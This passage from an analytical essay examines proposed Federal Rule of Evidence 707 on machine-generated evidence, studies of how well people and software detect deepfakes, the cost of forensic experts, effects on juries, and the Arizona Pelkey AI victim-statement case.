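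Opponents who thought the rule premature doubted that anyone offers such evidence. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem to address yet and said the committee should wait to see how AI develops. In a post on Xira, a practitioner complained that the committee was working on something "not that big of a problem" while deepfakes spread. The Justice Department told the committee in May that the problem had not yet appeared in court.

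Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the same meeting that defenders were already seeing this evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said it was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Owens cited Cellebrite, a tool investigators use to extract data from phones. She said a plain copy of a phone may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who is connected to whom is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under current law a judge could admit such an inference through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

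These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a judge admits a program's inference through a police officer's testimony and nobody mentions Rule 702, there may be no written opinion for a researcher to find. Prosecutors and defenders also have opposite interests, since prosecutors would often have to meet the new test and defenders would often benefit from it. The defenders' evidence is anecdotal, but it describes a specific practice, and a lack of reported opinions would do little to refute it.

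The Justice Department would prefer no rule, arguing that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties examine witnesses and present evidence. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), an article on an expert-witness directory. A careful judge could probably reach the right result without Rule 707. But Rule 611 contains no test of reliability and does not specify what the proponent must prove, so two judges could treat the same software quite differently.

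Other critics accepted the need for a rule but objected to linking it to Rule 702. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) released for the January hearing, one witness complained that the proposal would make readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee has partly addressed this by writing the four requirements into Rule 707 itself and listing questions about training data, validation and independent testing in the note. It refused to create a separate standard because the same program would then be subject to one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert appeared. That seems right, since a party should not be able to pick the easier test by deciding whether to call a witness.

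### An AI accounting report without an accountant

*AI in the Courtroom*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-written forensic accounting report. The program was trained on millions of financial records, and its report concludes that the government's theory does not match the data. Suppose the defendant is the finance director of a small building firm, accused of paying false invoices, and the only defence witness on the report is a paralegal who uploaded the firm's ledger and printed the result.

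The revised Rule 707 would apply, because an accountant who gave the same opinion would be testifying as an expert. The defence would have to give the prosecution reasonable notice and then show the judge, on the balance of probabilities, that the evidence meets each of the rule's four requirements, which are taken from Rule 702.

Under (a), the report must help the jury. An analysis of several thousand payments probably would, but a statement that the director did not intend to defraud would not. Rule 704(b) bars a human expert in a criminal case from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. The draft of Rule 707 does not include that ban, so the prosecution would have to rely on the helpfulness requirement or Rule 403 to exclude the statement.

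Under (b), the report must rest on sufficient facts or data. The judge would first ask whether the ledger was complete and whether anyone had compared it with the bank statements, then raise Rodriguez's question about training data. If the program was trained mainly on the accounts of large retailers, it may not recognise normal payments at a building firm that hires subcontractors by the week. The defence might answer by describing the training records or testing the program on similar firms, without handing over every record.

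Under (c), the methods must be reliable, and a single accuracy figure could mislead the judge. The developer might have tested the program on 1,000 sets of accounts, 50 of them fraudulent, and found that it caught 20 of the frauds and wrongly flagged 5 honest firms. The program would have been right 96.5 per cent of the time but missed 30 of the 50 frauds, or 60 per cent. The miss rate is the figure that matters here because the defence is relying on the program's failure to find fraud. The judge would also want to know whether anyone independent of the developer had run the test.

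Under (d), the report must reflect a reliable application of those methods to this case. The prosecution could ask what instructions the paralegal gave, whether she ran the program more than once, and whether she kept all the results. Rodriguez's point about updates also applies, because if the developer has replaced the tested version, the defence needs evidence that the new one performs equally well.

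The paralegal could answer few of these questions, and the judge would almost certainly exclude the report if she were the only source of proof. The defence would do better to use an expert who knows how the program works and how it performed in tests. The expert might not have to appear in court, since Roth noted that parties can already submit an expert's conclusions by affidavit in *Daubert* hearings. If the developer refused to share what the expert needed, the defence would probably be unable to use the report. Alternatively, an accountant could check the ledger independently, use the program as one aid and testify to her own opinion. Rule 702 would then apply directly, and the prosecution could cross-examine the accountant.

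### Where the proposal stands

Furman's report went to the Standing Committee's meeting of 3–4 June 2026 as an information item, so the committee was not asked to vote on Rule 707. The committee's chair, Judge James Dever, had already backed further study at the May meeting and suggested consulting experts. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) described the May decision as an agreement to "dramatically delay action".

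Lawyers for Civil Justice represents corporate defendants and their lawyers. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* described the purpose of the 15 October conference as deciding whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Brinsa observes that coverage of the meeting focused on the technology companies' warning about detection. Law360 reports that concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI have bogged down the AI project as a whole. Early approval of Rule 707 looks unlikely.

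The Advisory Committee has agreed that the revised rule would need another round of public comment. In May, Furman calculated that a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, publication in summer 2027 would push the earliest effective date to December 2029.

Until then, judges will have to manage AI evidence case by case, as Rodriguez proposed in 2023. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the federal trial court in eastern Virginia is unlikely to adopt uniform AI rules of its own before the national judiciary acts. The firm advises lawyers there to raise AI discovery and evidence issues early.

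## The cost of experts and the effect on juries

In his 2023 article, Rodriguez predicted "significant costs" whenever a party challenges an exhibit as a deepfake, because proving or disproving the claim would require expert testimony. By 2026 his warnings were stronger. At Techshow he said that "everybody will have to expert up", according to the ABA Journal, and that he did not know how anyone would justify the cost of forensics teams in an average employment discrimination case, let alone a family case in state court. At the January webinar he also asked whether there are enough experts. He wondered how often Felix Hernandez, the specialist on the panel, would have to travel the country to testify, and called the system "already bloated with expenses" (Nextpoint quotes both remarks).

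This worry assumes that jurors and lawyers cannot spot a good fake without help, and that experts can. The evidence is fairly good for the first assumption but mixed for the second.

### How well people and software detect fakes

Hernandez told the webinar that only 0.1 per cent of people can accurately detect deepfakes, even when they know they are looking for one. The figure almost certainly comes from iProov's *Most Consumers Can’t Identify AI-Generated Fakes; Take the Deepfake Detection Test* (2025), a press release from a company that sells identity checks. iProov showed real and fake images and videos to 2,000 consumers in Britain and the United States, and about two of them (0.1 per cent) judged every item correctly. The share of perfect scores depends heavily on the length of the test. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time has only about a 0.08 per cent chance of judging 20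 items correctly. The release gives neither the number of items nor the average score, so readers cannot work out how often a typical person is fooled.

For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues showed muted five-second clips of people speaking in public to about 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities. The students recognised 76.0 per cent of the real clips but only 52.6 per cent of the fakes, which came from recent video generators. They caught about 70 to 75 per cent of the fakes in two other collections, which relied more on altered faces and lip movements. They caught 25.2 per cent of the fakes from the most convincing generator, but they also called 24.0 per cent of the real clips fake, so in effect they could not tell that generator's clips from real footage.

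People may do better with familiar speakers. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants each judged four videos of public figures and correctly identified 72 per cent of the deepfakes and 79 per cent of the real videos. They were equally confident in their judgements of both, so a juror's confidence that a video is real may be a poor guide to whether it is. For still pictures of faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies and found that in many, untrained people did little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

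*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) offers the best comparison for the disputed voicemail. Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players caught 71.2 per cent of fake voices overall but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services, which are probably what a worker or manager without technical skill would use. Participants in all these tests had little information besides the clip. Jurors would also hear from the worker and the manager, and they might learn that the original file was missing.

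Software can detect fakes much better than people can, but not dependably. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 83.7 per cent on one family of newer speech models. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors. They scored each by the percentage chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50. The nine scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on an older set of fakes and between 44.0 and 69.7 on the new set. Old training data caused much of the problem. Retraining one detector on clips from a single new generator raised its average score from 76.0 to 82.3, but training it on a different generator lowered the score to 72.3.

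These results give some support to Rodriguez's doubt about what a judge should do with competing experts. On fakes made with Google's Veo 3.1, one of the nine detectors scored 76.6 and another scored 26.7, so the second usually rated the real clip as more suspicious than the fake. On one set of clips from Alibaba's Wan 2.2, the second detector scored 92.9 and the first scored 58.6. Two honest experts using these tools could easily disagree about the same video. Rule 702 and *Daubert* direct the judge to ask about error rates, but the error rate depends on which program made the video, and a party who faked it will not say which program they used.

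Even an accurate detector can mislead a court if fakes are rare. Suppose lawyers run 1,000 voicemails, 20 of them fake, through a detector that is right 94.5 per cent of the time on both real and fake recordings. The detector would catch about 19 fakes and wrongly flag about 54 genuine recordings, so roughly three-quarters of the flagged voicemails would be real. A positive result is much stronger evidence when there is already reason for suspicion, such as a missing phone. An expert who can examine the original file and the device is therefore likely to be more useful than one who only runs detection software on a copy.

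### Who can pay for an expert

Forensic analysis of a suspected deepfake can cost "tens of thousands of dollars", according to *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (Delfino, 2025). Delfino does not break the figure down, and a simple check of a file's history may cost much less. But even $20,000 is a lot in an ordinary employment case. Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, a worker at a company with 100 or fewer employees can recover at most $50,000 in compensatory and punitive damages, in addition to lost pay. (Race claims can avoid this cap under an older statute.) A $20,000 expert fee would be 40 per cent of the capped amount, not counting the lawyer's fees.

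Delfino explains why litigants can rarely recover what they spend on experts. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own costs, and in 1987 the Supreme Court limited what a winner can recover for an expert to small attendance and travel fees, unless Congress has authorised more. Congress has done so for federal job discrimination claims, where a judge may order a losing employer to pay the worker's expert fees, so Rodriguez's own example is one of the better cases for a litigant of modest means. But somebody still has to pay the expert before trial, and a worker who loses recovers nothing. Delfino adds that contingency fee agreements and litigation funders mostly cover lawyers rather than forensic tests.

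Family cases are harder because there is often no award of damages to pay for an expert. California lets family judges order one spouse to contribute to the other's costs, but that is little help when neither has money. In criminal cases, being unable to afford an expert can affect a defendant's liberty. Delfino describes Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania mother accused in 2021 of making deepfake videos to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. Spone could not afford a forensic examination and got one only because press coverage prompted a private firm to examine the files for free. Prosecutors later admitted they could not prove the videos were fake.

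Under Delfino's proposal, the party that introduces a deepfake, or alleges that the other side has, would initially pay for the forensic work. A party that showed financial hardship and a good-faith basis for its position could ask the judge to shift the cost to the opponent or appoint a neutral expert at the court's expense. The first part of the rule would be difficult to apply because nobody knows at the outset whether a disputed recording is a deepfake, so in practice the challenger would usually pay first. That would discourage careless accusations, and it is fair when an employer challenges a worker's voicemail, but it would be harsh on a poor defendant who had good reason to suspect a fake and could not yet prove it.

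Neutral experts are the more promising part of the proposal. Federal judges can already appoint them under Rule 706, and one shared expert costs less than two rival ones. The judge would also hear from an expert neither party chose. Delfino points out that courts usually split the bill between the parties and rarely excuse a party from paying because of hardship, so this would need to change for the poorest litigants to benefit. Neutral appointments would also not fix the shortage of experts, if Rodriguez is right that there is one.

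However, "everybody" is probably an exaggeration, because the discovery process Rodriguez himself trusts may expose some fakes without an expert. If the phone records already undermine the voicemail, the employer may not need an audio analyst. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe a Florida woman who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly fabricated text messages with AI. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges, and she complained that no one had verified the evidence. An ordinary check of both phones and the message accounts might have exposed the fabrication. The expensive cases will be those where the file's history looks clean or nobody can reconstruct it.

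### Whether jurors will stop trusting recordings

Rodriguez told the webinar that he was "more concerned about the effect on juries and jury trials" than about whether judges can spot altered images. Pfefferkorn predicted a "reverse CSI effect", named after a television drama about crime laboratories. Lawyers have long suspected that such programmes lead jurors to expect forensic proof from prosecutors. If jurors came to expect such proof for every video, a party with a genuine recording might hire an expert even when the other side had no evidence of fakery, which would raise costs.

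Müller and Choong have the best evidence that people are becoming more suspicious. In a 2021 version of their game, players correctly identified 72.7 per cent of genuine recordings. In the 2026 study, players identified 64.1 per cent, although their success with fakes had hardly changed. The researchers conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. This is plausible, but the later game also used genuine clips from newer collections, which may explain some of the drop. The players had also chosen to play a game about finding fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be of a voicemail.

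Falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can also make people doubt it. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants a video of a politician in a potentially scandalous incident, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. The false claim led more people to think the video was fake, and they rated the politician's leadership more highly as a result. In court, the other side could answer such a claim, and a judge could stop a lawyer from making it without basis. At least one jury was not persuaded by such a claim. Federal prosecutors charged Guy Reffitt over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and his lawyer claimed that incriminating video was a deepfake. The jury convicted him on all five counts.

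Other research suggests that jurors may trust recordings too much. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), most participants relied on a deepfake when judging a person's guilt, even after a specific warning that it was fake. In the first experiment, 75 people received the warning and watched the deepfake, and their average answer about guilt was close to "maybe yes". The average was near "impossible to say" among 100 people who watched a control video containing no information about guilt. Some participants who said they believed the warning were still influenced by the deepfake. The researchers could not rule out that the way they framed the task encouraged people to use the video.

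A judge who lets jurors see a recording and later tells them to ignore it may therefore fail to remove its influence. Attacking the speaker's credibility may not help either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes experiments with a deepfake of a witness accusing someone, in which a voiceover either undermined or supported the supposed witness's credibility. Undermining it did not make a warning more effective. Jawwaad Johnson, who directs the Center for Jury Studies at the National Center for State Courts, told Thomson Reuters that people often treat what AI produces as factual.

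Jurors could doubt a genuine recording after a lawyer calls it fake, and they could still be influenced by a fake after a judge has exposed it. But these experiments tested people individually, without opposing lawyers, cross-examination or deliberation. When jurors deliberate, they might correct one another's errors, or one confident juror might persuade the rest. Mock-jury research on deepfakes is hard to find, so Pfefferkorn's prediction that jurors will demand technical proof remains largely untested.

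### The Pelkey resentencing

An Arizona case shows that an openly artificial video can influence a judge. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played an AI-generated video in which her brother appeared to forgive his killer in words she had written. Judge Todd Lang praised the video and called the forgiveness genuine. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reported that he then imposed the maximum sentence of 10.5 years, although prosecutors had asked for nine.

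On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. According to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), the court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video. It found the artificial part unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as the victim's own, and it held that disclosing the use of AI did not fix this. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, he had to meet the demanding test of fundamental error, and he did.

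The video's effect on the sentence is less clear. The avatar expressed forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum sentence, yet he imposed the maximum. The appeals court could not determine exactly what part the video had played. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales said that she had intended to sway the judge, but that he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once. She is prepared to read the same words aloud at the new hearing.

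The case is consistent with the experiments on warnings, in which people knew that a video was fake and still relied on it. It also supports Rodriguez's remark that he is no smarter than the jurors when it comes to altered images, since an experienced judge was apparently moved by a video he knew was artificial. It is not evidence of a reverse CSI effect, because no jury saw the video and nobody disputed that AI had made it. One sentencing, where the usual rules of evidence did not apply, is also weak grounds for predicting how jurors would treat a disputed recording at trial.

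### How often fakes reach court

Confirmed deepfakes in court are rare. Heaton and colleagues, writing for the National Center for State Courts, describe *Mendones*, the California case with the crude witness videos, as apparently one of the first in which a court detected a deepfake offered as genuine evidence. They know of no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's survey found very few challenges in federal courts.

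By contrast, Heaton and colleagues count more than 550 instances of false citations or quotations from AI tools, over 350 of them by people without lawyers. The difference may be partly because anyone with a legal database can check a citation in minutes. A convincing fake recording may never be challenged, and if the parties settle, no judge will rule on it. There appears to be no central register of suspected fakes. The known cases also tend to involve poor fakes, because people notice those.

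Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County, California, has described how someone might give a county clerk a forged vehicle title to file, then obtain a certified copy to use as evidence. Courts ordinarily accept certified public records without a witness to authenticate them. Yew was describing a risk, not a case she had seen, but that risk is one reason a low count of challenged recordings is only limited reassurance. Heaton and colleagues also report that judges are concerned about doctored documents, which the federal survey's question about photographs, video and audio would have missed.

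One reply to these fears is that courts have dealt with forgery before. People retouched photographs in the nineteenth century, and courts learned to admit photographs though no machine could detect every alteration. They relied on a witness to vouch for the picture, on cross-examination, and on penalties for lying. These methods still work against many deepfakes. A worker who fakes a voicemail must testify about when it arrived and on which phone, and risks prosecution for perjury.

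The comparison is less reassuring when an honest witness vouches for a fake, as the colleague who recognises the manager's voice might. Even for ordinary video, American courts lack consistent guidance on storage, presentation and use, according to the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, which brought together specialists in law and media forensics in April 2025. The history is a good reason to expect courts to adapt, but we can't tell from it how many people will lose cases in the meantime.

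The Advisory Committee has argued for waiting, but there is too little evidence to apply its argument to state family courts, where fewer people can afford an expert. A survey asking family judges about suspected fakes, including documents and text messages, would test Rodriguez's fears better than another count of published rulings.
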